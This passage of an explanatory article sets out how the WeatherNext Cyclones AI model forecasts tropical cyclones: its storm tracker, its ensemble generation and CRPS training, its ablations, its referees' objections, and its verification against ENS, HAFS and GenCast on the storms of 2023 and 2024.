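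Sixty points out of a million would have little effect on the total error. To compensate, the developers gave a weight of 10 to errors in whether a storm existed, its wind speed and its pressure. Errors in the height of the pressure levels, for example, had a weight of 0.5. The developers also filled in missing wind radii that had to be zero. A storm with a maximum wind of 45 knots, for example, has no 50- or 64-knot winds, so both of those radii are zero. The developers left other missing radii blank.

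### Turning the maps back into a storm

A forecaster needs a path and a wind speed, so after each forecast a tracker has to convert the maps back into a table. Trackers for other weather models look for physical signs of a cyclone. TempestExtremes, one of the most widely used, searches for low pressure at the surface with warm air above it. Such trackers depend on thresholds that researchers often tune to one ocean or one model (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *TC2 ver. 1.0*).

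The tracker for WeatherNext Cyclones follows the peak in the existence channel instead. It starts at the observed position if the storm has already formed. For the position six hours later, it looks for a peak near the last position and rejects any candidate with an existence value below 0.3. A step called pruning stops the track from jumping to a false position. The tracker repeats this process at every step of every ensemble member, and it can also start a new track where a storm forms during the forecast.

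The threshold of 0.3 is a rule of thumb. When asked to justify it, the developers said that true peaks have a value of 1 in the training data, so 0.3 quickly rules out weak candidates. They did not report trying other values.

Once the tracker has found the storm's centre, it calculates the storm's properties from the four surrounding grid points by bilinear interpolation, an average that gives nearer points more weight. For example, the wind channel might have 90 knots at the south-west point, 98 at the south-east, 94 at the north-west and 102 at the north-east. If the centre lies a quarter of the way from west to east, the interpolated wind at that position is 92 knots on the southern edge and 96 on the northern edge. If the centre is also halfway from south to north, the forecast is the midpoint of those two values, 94 knots. The first version of the tracker averaged over a wider area,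 which blurred the wind radii in particular, and the developers replaced it in September 2025.

Because the existence channel comes from official records, the model also learned how the agencies decide when a patch of bad weather counts as a cyclone. The developers expected it to do this much better than ENS, which they described as overly sensitive. They did not score this skill separately because the recorded time and place of a storm's formation are especially uncertain. Some NHC forecasters asked that future versions not rely on the center's live judgement of whether a cyclone exists, so that the model's assessment would be independent.

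### A one-way link between weather and storm

The storm channels are outputs only. In kashif's version, the program discards them after each step instead of feeding them into the next. A predicted wind of 120 knots at 24 hours therefore has no effect on the prediction for 30 hours. The weather maps contain their own copy of the storm, usually a weaker one, which does carry over from step to step. The storm's observed wind at the start isn't an input either. The developers use it only afterwards, to adjust the finished forecast to match the latest observations, as forecasters do with other models.

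This one-way link led to the most probing objection in the *Peer Review File*. A referee argued that the model was really a global weather model "augmented by a cyclone-aware diagnostic/downscaling module". In a fully coupled model, changes in the storm's core could alter the weather around it. The referee considered the term "paradigm shift" in the manuscript overstated, and asked why the developers had trained the two parts together instead of adding a separate program to a good weather model to estimate the storm's properties. The referee also worried that these properties might jump from one step to the next, since nothing ties each prediction to the one before.

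The developers agreed that the link runs only one way and changed the text to say that the model infers a storm's properties rather than simulating them. They had deliberately left out the reverse link because it might have made the model do worse in live use. The network would have received carefully revised best-track values during training, but rougher estimates with different errors in live use.

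They argued that the predicted weather changes smoothly, which keeps the storm's properties fairly smooth too, without large jumps. Frequent jumps in wind speed would also have caused many false alarms for rapid intensification, which they had not seen. They conceded that they could not rule out minor inconsistencies.

They argued for joint training because fewer than 5,000 cyclones is little data for a large network, while the weather archive is enormous. A network that has learned to predict the weather can apply much of what it learned to predicting cyclones. They suggested that training on storm records could in turn improve the predicted weather around a cyclone.

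### What the storm records added

The developers used storms from 2023 to test both parts of their method with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to find out how much it contributes. Alet and colleagues describe the results in the study's supplement.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect on track | Effect on intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm records added to the training | TempestExtremes as the tracker | Marginal gain at 5.25 to 7 days | Negligible |
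| Learned storm channels and the new tracker in place of TempestExtremes | The jointly trained network | Small gain at short lead times | Consistent gain |

In the first comparison, TempestExtremes used only the predicted weather, not the storm channels, and estimated the wind from the central pressure. Any improvement therefore had to come from better weather maps. The improvement was statistically significant but slight, and it appeared only late in the forecast. The developers also found that global weather forecasts were practically the same with and without the storm records.

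The second comparison used the same network on both sides and shows that the improvement in intensity came from predicting the wind directly, which was consistently more accurate than working it out from the pressure. The track gain at short lead times can be explained by rounding. TempestExtremes places each storm on a grid point, which on a 28 km grid moves its position by about 11 km on average. That is noticeable at 12 hours, when the NHC's own average error is only 37 km.

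The developers described these results more strongly to the referee, writing that joint training "substantially reduces intensity error" compared with a separate approach and that the ablations demonstrated "a meaningful coupling" between weather and storm. But the supplement's intensity comparison used a jointly trained network on both sides, so it measures the benefit of the storm channels, not of joint training. When the developers isolated joint training, its effect on intensity was negligible. In another reply in the same file, they wrote more cautiously that joint training "slightly improves" track forecasts.

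The referee had proposed a finished weather model with a separately trained storm module, and neither ablation tests that design. The developers came close to it when they trained only the storm layer for 5,000 steps, but the supplement has no scores from that stage. Training on storm records was clearly worthwhile for intensity. It remains unproven whether that training had to happen inside the weather model, although a single model is easier to maintain, as the developers also argued. The referee was satisfied that they had mostly addressed the concerns.

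### Why a 28 km grid might be enough

Before this model, a fine grid seemed essential for predicting intensity. Google DeepMind describes its data as 100 times coarser than those of traditional models. The exact ratio depends on which model is used for comparison. One 28 km cell covers the same area as about ten ENS cells or nearly 200 cells in the HAFS nest. The company says the accuracy of the forecasts has surprised scientists and that explaining it fully is "an open research question".

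The referee who objected to the one-way link also saw a contradiction here. The developers had criticised other AI models because coarse data underestimate a storm's wind, yet WeatherNext Cyclones starts from the same coarse data. The developers replied that the other models' forecasts take the maximum wind from the predicted surface wind and so inherit its bias. They said WeatherNext Cyclones estimates the maximum from all the weather variables together, using a relationship it learned from storms whose real strength was on record.

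An independent test supports the first half of that answer. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) examined FGN's gridded weather forecasts for 2025 cyclones that reached hurricane strength. FGN is the type of network that WeatherNext Cyclones uses. It predicted storm positions better than ENS for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. But its strongest gridded winds were still too weak, even compared with ECMWF's own analyses, and the bias was about as large as GenCast's, so a better network did not fix the problem on its own.

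That study also hints at why the second half might work. After allowing for the overall bias, the researchers found that FGN reproduced the relationship between wind and central pressure in ECMWF's analyses. So a forecast map can apparently have the wrong wind speed and still contain good information about the storm's strength.

SHIPS, an older statistical model that for years beat a physics-based hurricane model, also works largely from a storm's surroundings. The inputs to WeatherNext Cyclones include wind at different heights, humidity and sea temperature at every point around the storm, so the network may have learned a far more elaborate version of what SHIPS does. But nobody appears to have shown this directly, for instance by removing some of the inputs and measuring how much worse the forecasts become.

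The advantage over HAFS is also partly statistical, because the study compares an ensemble average with a single HAFS forecast, and averaging cancels out some of the random error. The supplement acknowledges this and adds that forecasters use the models this way.

Alet and colleagues found that a smaller version of the model, though less accurate than the full one, still mostly beat the earlier models on track, intensity and size. This is the hardest result to explain, because the smaller version's grid points are one degree, or 111 km, apart. If a storm's strongest winds are 40 km from its centre, the whole ring of those winds can fit inside one grid cell.

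## How the model produces many forecasts of one storm

WeatherNext Cyclones makes 50 forecasts from one pair of analyses, and they differ in where a storm will go and how strong it will get. If they differ too much or too little, the probabilities that forecasters read from them will be wrong. Each forecast must also show weather that could really happen. The model produces the forecasts with a functional generative network, a method that Alet and colleagues first described in their June 2025 preprint on the weather-only version.

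### Thirty-two random numbers

A network with fixed settings always gives the same output for the same input, so an ensemble needs a source of randomness. The developers put the randomness inside the network rather than adding random noise to the input at every grid point. The *Peer Review File* reports that, in their informal tests, adding noise to the input tended to leave fine-grained artefacts in the forecast maps.

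At each six-hour step, the program draws 32 random numbers from a bell curve and passes them to the network's normalisation layers. Each point on the network's mesh holds a list of 768 numbers that describe the weather around it. A normalisation layer puts this list on a standard scale, then stretches and shifts it:

new value = a(z) × (old value − mean) / standard deviation + b(z)

In an ordinary network, a and b are constants after training. Here the network has learned to compute them from z, the 32 random numbers. Suppose an old value is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. One draw of z might give a = 1.1 and b = 0.2, so the new value is 1.1 × 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.85. Another might give a = 0.9 and b = −0.1, so the new value is 1.25. These differences pass through the rest of the network and produce different forecasts.

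The same stretches and shifts apply at every point on the globe, so a draw changes how the network forecasts everywhere. This makes it hard for the wind in one grid cell to change without the wind in neighbouring cells changing too. If one draw strengthens the high-pressure area north of Marlow, the invented storm, the winds around that area should also strengthen and push Marlow onto a different path.

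The preprint describes this as drawing a new network each time:

θ = θ* + Δε

Here θ is the full set of the network's settings, θ* is their average, ε is the random draw, and Δ is a learned matrix that determines how far each setting moves. The word "functional" refers to the network being a mathematical function. Weather agencies similarly vary the parameters inside a physics-based model to get an ensemble.

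The model draws 32 new random numbers for every member at every step, so each member's 15-day forecast uses 60 draws, or 1,920 random numbers. Each draw has to account for all the random variation in a map of about 87 million values.

### Four copies and one starting map

The random draws represent uncertainty that would remain even with a perfect network. Two atmospheres with different thunderstorms can look identical on a 28 km grid, and small differences grow over time. The choice of network adds more uncertainty, because different networks could fit the same limited training data and still produce different forecasts for next week. To represent this second uncertainty, the developers trained four copies of the network, each from different random initial settings. Each member uses the same copy for all 60 steps. Each copy makes 16 members, and the program keeps 50 of the 64, taking 13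 from each of the first two copies and 12 from each of the others.

*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the model's successor, gives a practical reason for this second source of variety. A network learns from its errors on the training data how widely to spread its forecasts. Its errors on new weather are larger, so the learned spread is too narrow. For the new model, the researchers trained only two copies, but they also switched off random parts of the network in each member, which widens the spread again.

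A referee asked the developers to justify using four copies by testing fewer. They replied that each extra copy requires another full training run, and that informal tests with more than four had shown no significant gain. They did not report results for two or three. During development of the weather-only version, one copy produced several unstable forecasts, so the developers discarded it and trained a replacement.

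All 50 members start from the same analysis. ECMWF's ENS also varies the starting state, because nobody knows the present weather perfectly. The first manuscript implied that the new method covered this uncertainty too, but the developers corrected the text after a referee questioned how it could.

Training probably makes up for some of this. The network learned from real analyses, which contain errors, so the spread of its forecasts should allow for the errors of a typical analysis. But it has no direct information about whether today's analysis is worse than usual, as it might be for a storm like Otis that no aircraft has reached. In tests of the weather-only version on data from 2023, the ensemble's spread was close to the size of its errors at all lead times, which suggests that the total uncertainty was about right on average for ordinary weather.

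### Size and training stages

Each copy has 24 transformer layers and about 180 million parameters, the settings that training adjusts, compared with 16 layers and about 57 million parameters in GenCast. In the supplement to the *Nature* study, Alet and colleagues list six training stages for each copy.

| Stage | Training steps | Grid spacing | Time step | Weather data | What the developers trained |
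|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400,000 | 1° | 12 hours | ERA5 | Weather network |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1° | 6 hours | ERA5 | Weather network |
| 3 | 32,000 | 0.25° | 6 hours | ERA5 | Weather network |
| 4 | 5,000 | 0.25° | 6 hours | ERA5 | Storm layer only |
| 5 | 20,000 | 0.25° | 6 hours | ERA5 | Whole network |
| 6 | 18,000 | 0.25° | 6 hours | ECMWF's operational analyses | Whole network, over one to eight time steps |

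The first two stages make up 87% of the steps. They require relatively little computation because a one-degree grid has only about a sixteenth as many points as the final one. The network can keep what it has learned when the grid changes because it applies the same settings at every point.

The change to the finer grid required one adjustment. The new grid had sixteen times as many points, but the mesh had only four times as many, so each mesh point received about four times as many signals. The developers divided the sum of those signals by four to keep it about as large as it had been during training on the coarser grid.

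In the last stage of training, the developers gradually lengthened the practice forecasts from six hours to 48. They used 8,000 training steps at six hours, 4,000 at 12 hours and 1,000 at each longer range.

### How training scores a pair of forecasts

In the earlier example of a storm in one of two neighbouring cells, training on squared error favoured a blurred forecast. The developers needed a score that favours the right amount of variety instead. They chose the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which forecasters already used to grade ensembles. For a single quantity, such as the wind at one place, it is

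CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the wind will be x or less, and y is the wind that actually occurred. The term 1(x ≥ y) is 0 when x is below y and 1 otherwise, as F(x) would be in a perfect forecast. The score measures the gap between the two curves, so a lower score is better.

An ensemble has only a few members, not a full curve, so the developers estimate the score from those. For N members x₁ to x_N, the "fair" version is

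fair CRPS = (1/N) × Σ |xᵢ − y| − 1/(2N(N − 1)) × Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The second sum covers every ordered pair of members. The first term is the members' average error, and the second gives credit for their disagreement. In training the developers used two members, which reduces the formula to

score = (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) / 2 − |x₁ − x₂| / 2

Suppose the two forecasts are 100 and 120 knots and the actual wind is 130. The errors are 30 and 10, which average 20. Subtracting half the 20-knot difference between the forecasts gives a score of 20 − 10 = 10. The older version of the estimate has N² in place of N(N − 1), which halves the amount subtracted here and gives a score of 15. Training on that version with only two members would make the forecasts too similar.

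If the actual wind had been 110 knots, both errors would have been 10 knots, and the score would have been 10 − 10 = 0. The score is zero whenever the outcome lies between the two forecasts, however far apart they are, so forecasts of 0 and 200 knots would score zero for every hurricane on record.

This doesn't reward wild guessing, because the network can't arrange for its two forecasts to fall on opposite sides. Each comes from a separate random draw, and sometimes both will be too high or too low. Suppose Marlow's wind on Wednesday is equally likely to be 100 or 120 knots, and nothing in the starting data shows which. Over many such cases, four ways of forecasting would have these average scores:

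| Each member's forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always 100 knots | 10 |
| Always 110 knots | 10 |
| 100 or 120 knots, with equal probability | 5 |
| 80 or 140 knots, with equal probability | 15 |

With the third method, the two members differ half the time and score zero. The other half of the time they agree and are either exactly right or wrong by 20 knots, for an average score of 10. The overall average is therefore 5, and no other method can do better. The method with too much spread does worst, even though it also scores zero half the time.

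*Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) notes a related weakness, which is that the fair score barely constrains an ensemble's spread when most members match the observation exactly. With two members, if one matches exactly, the score is zero wherever the other lies. Other developers have dealt with this by mixing the fair score with the older one.

During training, the developers used only two members, the minimum for measuring disagreement. When a referee asked why, they replied that more members would make each score less noisy without changing its average, and that they preferred to use the same amount of computing to train on more dates. The full training score is a weighted average over every variable, height and place.

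### One pass instead of forty

GenCast is a diffusion model, which means it makes a forecast by gradually removing noise from a map. It needs about 40 passes through its network for each forecast step, while WeatherNext Cyclones needs one.

GenCast's steps are 12 hours long, so a 15-day forecast takes 30 steps and about 1,200 passes. WeatherNext Cyclones takes 60 steps but only 60 passes. Although that is a twentieth as many passes, the developers report that it produces forecasts only eight times faster, presumably because each pass goes through a larger network. Needing fewer passes makes an ensemble of 1,000 members practical and makes it easier to train the network on several steps in a row.

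The larger network explains only part of the improvement in accuracy. In the preprint, Alet and colleagues compared GenCast with three versions of the new method on global weather in 2023. They counted each combination of variable, height and lead time as a separate target.

| Version of the new method | Targets where it matched or beat GenCast | Average improvement in CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| GenCast's size and time step, one copy, trained on single steps | 91% | 2.7% |
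| The same, also trained on up to eight steps | 99.8% | 4% |
| Full size, four copies, 6-hour steps | 99.9% | 6.5% |

The new method was therefore better even at GenCast's size, though more than half of the final gain came from the additions. A referee suggested that classifier-free guidance might also improve GenCast. This technique usually makes individual samples look better but less varied, and the developers doubted that it would help an ensemble, which depends on variety.

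GenCast has one advantage in principle because it learns to produce a whole map at once. Its training depends on how the parts of the map fit together, whereas the training score for WeatherNext Cyclones is computed separately for each value.

### Whether the forecasts are realistic weather

Statisticians call the probabilities for one quantity at one place a marginal distribution, and the probabilities for all quantities and places together a joint distribution. A network could get every marginal distribution right and still produce impossible weather, because marginal distributions don't describe how quantities and places depend on each other.

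The earlier example of two neighbouring cells, one with a 100-knot storm and the other with a 20-knot wind, shows how. The table compares three ways of forecasting them, scored first on each cell and then on the highest wind in the pair.

| Each member's forecast | Average score per cell | Average score for the highest wind |
|---|---|---|
| 60 knots in both cells | 40 | 40 |
| One storm, in either cell with equal probability | 20 | 0 |
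| 100 or 20 knots in each cell, chosen separately | 20 | 5 |

The per-cell score correctly penalises the blurred forecast, but it cannot distinguish between the other two, even though the last method puts two storms side by side in a quarter of its members and none in another quarter. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), a paper on NVIDIA's later ensemble model, makes the same point about whole maps. Shuffling the members of a perfect ensemble separately at each point would make the maps physically impossible but would not change the CRPS.

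In the first round of review, a referee called this "a central scientific question". The referee wrote that the ensemble might be well calibrated at each point but still have the wrong amount of variation at some scales, or winds and pressures that are inconsistent with each other. The referee also worried that forecasts might drift away from realistic weather over many steps.

The developers' best explanation for why this mostly doesn't happen is that the model has few random inputs. To forecast the two cells separately, a network would need a different random number for each, and the model has only 32 numbers for a million grid points. The easiest way to score well everywhere may therefore be to learn how the weather in different places varies together. Alet and colleagues present this as speculation and acknowledge that it guarantees nothing. In their reply to the referee, they called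 the result surprising and left a full investigation to others.

The study's supplement includes several additional tests. In the first, the researchers pooled the forecasts over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across, taking either the average or the highest value in each area, and then calculated the CRPS. The last column of the table above does this for two cells, which reveals the impossible forecasts. WeatherNext Cyclones beat GenCast in every comparison of averages and in 99% of the comparisons of highest values.

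The second test used quantities that the network does not predict directly. Wind speed is calculated from separate predictions of the wind's eastward and northward components, so it will be wrong if they are inconsistent with each other. At short lead times, the model's CRPS was about 10% better than GenCast's for wind speed and about 15% better for the difference in height between two pressure levels. That difference reflects the temperature of the air between the levels, which matters for cyclones because their cores are warm. Both advantages shrank at longer lead times.

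Neither test isolates the joint distribution, because a model with better forecasts at single points also tends to have better pooled scores. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) describes a more direct method, which is to shuffle the ensemble members separately at each place and measure how much the score changes. The supplement's tests of joint structure do not include this. Another referee pointed out that derived quantities are an indirect measure, and the developers answered that they chose these two for their practical importance.

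In the preprint, the weather-only version improved on GenCast by an average of 6.5% at single points, 8.7% on pooled averages and 7.5% on pooled highest values. This is some evidence that the network did not improve its single-point scores by sacrificing realistic patterns, because that should have made the pooled gains smaller.

The third test compared power spectra, which show how much a map varies at each scale, from continents down to a few grid cells. A blurred forecast varies too little at small scales. According to *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, models trained on CRPS tend to have this fault. The spectra of WeatherNext Cyclones generally matched those of the real analyses, but some variables had slightly too much fine detail, with a spike at the spacing of the network's mesh. The spike was larger than any in GenCast's forecasts, though tiny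 compared with the main weather patterns.

The artefacts are visible in some maps, such as the preprint's 15-day forecast of humidity at a height of about 9 km, which has a faint honeycomb pattern that follows the mesh. Such patterns appeared mostly in humidity at high altitude, where errors had little weight in training. The developers suspect that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few, which would force neighbouring points to vary together more than they should.

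The forecasts showed little sign of drift within their 15 days. When the researchers trained the weather-only version only on single steps, about 0.1% of its forecasts had broken down into obvious nonsense by day 15. They found no such cases after training it on up to eight steps. They did not test forecasts longer than 15 days, which are outside the model's purpose.

For cyclones, the most useful evidence comes from TempestExtremes. It can follow a storm only if low pressure at the surface and warm air above it stay together from one map to the next. In the ablations, its track errors on the model's weather maps were close to those of the model's own tracker. The forecast maps therefore contain storms that hold together and move to nearly the right places, even though the training score didn't measure whether the pressure in a map matched the temperature above it.

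## Tests on the storms of 2023 and 2024

After the 2023 and 2024 seasons had ended, the developers ran WeatherNext Cyclones on storms from both years to see how closely its forecasts matched what happened. They compared its errors with those of the models that forecasters had at the time. The "extra day" and the "decade of progress" in Google DeepMind's announcement both come from these tests.

### How the comparison worked

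The developers trained a separate version of the model for each test year. The version for 2023 learned from data up to the end of 2022, and the version for 2024 from data up to the end of 2023. When two referees asked why, the developers replied in the *Peer Review File* that this imitates live use, in which a model can learn from every season before the one it has to forecast. They kept the rest of the training procedure the same and pooled the errors from both years to get a larger sample.

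The developers compared the model mainly with three others. They chose ENS as the leading physics-based model for tracks, HAFS as the leading one for intensity and wind radii, and GenCast to represent earlier AI models. HAFS forecasts were available only for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, so comparisons with it cover only those two basins. ENS moved to a finer grid in June 2023, but almost all the test cases in those basins came after the upgrade.

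For GenCast, the developers used winds estimated from its central pressures because, they said, its raw winds would have made the comparison "trivially easy". A referee called their 1977 pressure formula simple and dated, and suggested a newer one. The developers said they had no capacity to test it, but they did not expect a newer formula to make GenCast or ENS more accurate than HAFS on intensity.

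The scoring followed the NHC's procedure. A case is one forecast at one lead time, such as Monday's forecast of Marlow's wind on Wednesday. A case counted only if every model in the comparison still predicted the storm at that time and the real storm was then tropical or subtropical. For an ensemble, at least 30% of the members had to predict the storm, and the mean included only those members.

These rules left the following numbers of cases in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific:

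| Comparison | 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track and intensity, against global physics-based models | 720 | 390 | 103 |
| Track and intensity, against regional physics-based models | 718 | 390 | 216 |
| Reach of 34-knot winds, against ENS and HAFS | 695 | 386 | 201 |
| Reach of 64-knot winds, against ENS and HAFS | 247 | 127 | 65 |

The cases are not independent. A hurricane that lasts eight days can supply about 30 forecasts, and a model that misjudges the steering winds in one will probably do so in the next. To account for this, Alet and colleagues drew whole storms at random from the test set, with repeats, and recalculated the difference between two models. They did this 1,000 times. A lead that depends on two or three storms disappears in many of these samples. They called a difference significant if its p-value was below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce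 one that large less than 5% of the time.

### Forecasts that arrive late

In their main tests, the developers used model runs from six hours earlier and shifted them to match each storm's latest position and wind, as forecasters do.

Suppose Monday's 06:00 run predicted that Marlow's wind would be 40 knots at noon, when it was actually 45, and placed its centre 15 nautical miles too far south. In the simplest form of the correction, a program moves the whole forecast track 15 nautical miles north and adds 5 knots to every predicted wind. The result counts as a forecast made at noon, so its 24-hour prediction is the corrected 30-hour prediction from the 06:00 run.

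The developers took the latest positions and winds from data that forecasters record in real time. They called the correction "earlification" in the first manuscript. A referee could not find the word in the literature on tropical cyclones, so they changed it to the more usual "interpolation".

ENS takes longer to arrive than WeatherNext Cyclones, so forecasters normally have to use an ENS run that is 12 hours old. In the tests, the developers treated the ENS run as six hours old, like their own model's. This helped ENS, so WeatherNext Cyclones' lead should be larger in practice, perhaps by a few hours.

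The tests also helped WeatherNext Cyclones by starting its tracker from each storm's position in the best track, which analysts revise after the event. In live use, the tracker has to start from a rougher estimate made at the time. The effect is probably small, because the tracker needs the starting position only to find the right peak in the existence channel.

### Track

At five days, the model missed the storm's centre by about 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ENS and 335 km for GenCast, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект навчився передбачати траєкторію ураганів на добу раніше* (2026). Its error was therefore 38% smaller than ENS's and 31% smaller than GenCast's. The 140 km difference from ENS matches the figure Google DeepMind (2025) gave when it first announced the results for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. The company added that the model's five-day forecasts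 were about as accurate as ENS's forecasts at three and a half days.

The developers also tested five other physics-based models. WeatherNext Cyclones had a lower average track error than any of them at every lead time up to five days. HRES, ECMWF's main single forecast, was the most accurate of the five at short range, and it had a lower average track error than ENS at lead times shorter than three and a half days.

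HAFS forecast tracks more accurately than the other regional models but was clearly less accurate than the best global ones. When a referee asked why such a detailed model was worse at forecasting tracks, the developers relayed three explanations from discussions with NHC forecasters. Information about the large-scale winds can get lost where the model's grids meet. Its designers tuned some settings for intensity rather than track. And because HAFS makes only one forecast, it has no ensemble to average.

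Error maps show that the model improved on ENS in all oceans and did much worse in only a few places. A referee noticed that the gains looked largest where storms changed direction. This is plausible, since a small error in the timing of a turn can put the forecast track far from the storm's actual path, but the developers did not test for this pattern.

Most of the track gain probably comes from better general weather forecasts. In a separate test on global weather in 2023, Alet and colleagues found that, at the same CRPS, the model could forecast an average of 26 hours further ahead than ENS and 19 hours further ahead than GenCast. Its gain over ENS on cyclone tracks worldwide was similar, at 27 hours. The ablations also support this explanation, because adding storm records to the training barely improved the tracks.

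The developers graded the whole ensemble as well as its average. For positions they used the energy score, which extends the CRPS from single numbers to points on a map:

energy score = average distance from the members to the real storm − ½ × average distance between members

The researchers also sorted the forecast probabilities into bands 10 percentage points wide and checked how often the forecast event happened in each band. By this measure, the model's track probabilities were more reliable than those of ENS or GenCast, and its wind probabilities were more reliable than those of ENS.

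### Intensity

Google DeepMind's chart shows an average intensity error of around 11 knots for the model's three-day forecasts. That is nearly 3 knots less than the NHC's Atlantic average in the 2010s, although those were different storms.

WeatherNext Cyclones had a lower average intensity error than every physics-based model at almost all lead times. Its lead was wide and consistent over ENS but narrower over HAFS. Alet and colleagues mapped the intensity errors and found more places where HAFS did better, with no clear pattern by ocean or distance from land. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the model's wind forecast for a particular storm on a particular day will be better than the HAFS forecast.

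An average can also hide a weakness in the storms that matter most. A referee asked whether the model's advantage depended on a storm's strength, and the developers answered with three sets of correlations:

| Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's track error and its intensity error | −0.12 to 0.10 |
| The model's intensity error and the storm's actual strength | About 0.38 to 0.50 |
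| The model's lead over HAFS on intensity and the storm's actual strength | About 0, not significant |

The model's advantage over HAFS is unlikely to have come from weak storms alone, because the developers found no correlation between the advantage and storm intensity. They concluded that the advantage was uniform from weak storms to major hurricanes, but failing to find a correlation in a few hundred overlapping forecasts doesn't prove that there is none.

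If WeatherNext Cyclones' lead is the same number of knots at every storm strength, while forecast errors grow with strength, the improvement is proportionally smaller for the strongest storms. A lead of 3 knots, for example, would be 30% of a 10-knot error but only 12% of a 25-knot error.

### Wind radii

In training, the developers had entered zero for missing wind radii that had to be zero, such as the 64-knot radius of a storm with winds below 64 knots. They then had to decide whether to do the same in the tests. Including these cases makes the sample larger but easier, because any model that correctly forecasts winds below 64 knots gets a perfect score for the 64-knot radius. The NHC leaves them out and scores a radius only when the real storm and all the forecasts reach that radius's wind speed.

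The researchers tried both methods. WeatherNext Cyclones beat ENS and HAFS throughout with one method and on all but one day with the other. The researchers told the referees that they had chosen the NHC's method, and the 34-knot radius as the main measure, before seeing these results.

The 34-knot radius was a sensible choice because three times as many cases had 34-knot winds as had 64-knot winds. There is much less evidence on hurricane-force winds, which do most of the structural damage. At five days, it comes from 65 forecasts of a much smaller number of storms.

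### Rapid intensification

An ensemble does not give a yes or no answer about rapid intensification. A forecaster has to choose how many members must predict it before treating it as the forecast, and that choice involves a trade-off. Suppose that out of 100 forecasts, the storm rapidly intensifies in 10:

| Members required | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of events caught | Share of alarms that were right |
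|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 2 | 12 | 80% | 40% |
| 60% | 4 | 6 | 1 | 40% | 80% |

Meteorologists often combine these numbers in the critical success index, which is the number of events caught divided by the total of events caught, events missed and false alarms. The index is 8/22 for the lower threshold and 4/11 for the higher one, or 36% in both cases. A cautious forecaster might still prefer the lower threshold.

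The developers plotted their model's results as a curve, with a point for every threshold. HAFS makes a single forecast, so it has only one point. In the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, the model often had a larger share of correct alarms than HAFS for the same share of events caught. One referee found this improvement difficult to see in the original figure, and the developers rewrote the explanation.

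This test covered only the first 24 hours of each forecast, as the NHC's procedure does. It therefore provides little evidence about the model's warnings of rapid intensification several days ahead. Gizmodo praised the model for such a warning during Hurricane Melissa.

### The extra day and the decade

The study's abstract, as quoted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*, gives an average lead-time gain of "a day or more" over leading operational models. Google DeepMind's charts for track, intensity and wind radii each show a gap of roughly a day.

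Alet and colleagues converted the new model's advantage over an older model in 2023 and 2024 into years of progress by comparing it with the older model's improvement over a decade. They measured both in hours of lead time at a fixed average error.

| | Track | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | ENS | HWRF |
| Area | Worldwide | Atlantic and eastern Pacific |
| Periods compared | 2005–2014 and 2015–2024 | 2009–2014 and 2019–2024 |
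| Level of error | 300 km | 15 knots |
| Older model's gain in a decade | About 22 hours | About 31 hours |
| New model's lead over it | 27 hours | 40 hours |
| Equivalent progress at that rate | About 12 years | About 13 years |

The track calculation is sound, because it compares one ensemble average with another and the 22-hour figure is close to the usual estimate of a day per decade. The developers' claim would have been stronger if they had used distance instead of time. ENS reduced its error by 65 km in the decade, and the new model reduced it by a further 100 km, which is about 15 years of improvement at ENS's rate.

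The result depends on the chosen level of error. For example, the gain was a day and a half at five days in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. The two ENS periods also contain different storms, and one set may have been easier to forecast, although averaging over ten seasons should even out most of the difference.

The decade of progress also builds on earlier work in physics-based forecasting. The supplement acknowledges that WeatherNext Cyclones benefits from most of the same advances that improved ENS, because it learned from ECMWF's analyses and starts every forecast from one.

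The intensity calculation is weaker because HWRF was no longer the leading hurricane model. HAFS and HMON, another US regional model, have superseded it. The developers chose HWRF because it had run for longer than any other regional model. HAFS entered service only in 2023, so it has no ten-year record from which to measure progress. That is a good reason to use HWRF for the historical rate of progress, but the 40-hour lead is therefore over an older model. The supplement gives no equivalent figure for HAFS.

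Forty hours corresponds to a reduction of only 4 knots in average intensity error, because these errors grow slowly after the first few days.

The developers measured HWRF's progress over its best years, after the long plateau in intensity forecasts had ended, which made a decade of that progress harder to beat than an average decade's.

### An average against a single forecast

HAFS and HWRF each produce one forecast of a storm, while the published scores for WeatherNext Cyclones come from the average of up to 50 forecasts. One referee called this unfair and asked for scores for the individual forecasts or a consistent comparison of averages.

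A rough calculation shows how much averaging can help. In a perfectly calibrated ensemble, the real storm behaves like one more member. If the members vary around the true average with a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared errors are

single member: 2σ²

mean of N members: σ² × (1 + 1/N)

For 50 members, the typical error of a single member is √(2 / 1.02), or about 1.4, times that of the ensemble mean. If the errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 11 knots for the mean would correspond to about 15 knots for one member. The difference is about as large as the model's 4-knot lead over HWRF, so averaging could account for all of it. A single member of WeatherNext Cyclones may therefore forecast intensity no better than a single run of a good regional model.

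The developers replied that the supplement showed both kinds of comparison. The published version contains no scores for individual ensemble members. In it, the developers defend comparing ensemble means with single forecasts as normal forecasting practice and add that the NHC also grades them alongside each other.

That argument is persuasive for practical forecasting, which depends on the guidance available by the deadline. Fifty runs of HAFS would take far more computing power than NOAA has assigned to it, whereas 50 runs of WeatherNext Cyclones take little. But the objection matters for the scientific claim. The results show that the average of many WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts beats a single HAFS forecast, not that a network with a 28 km grid represents a storm's strength better than a physics-based model with a 2 km grid.

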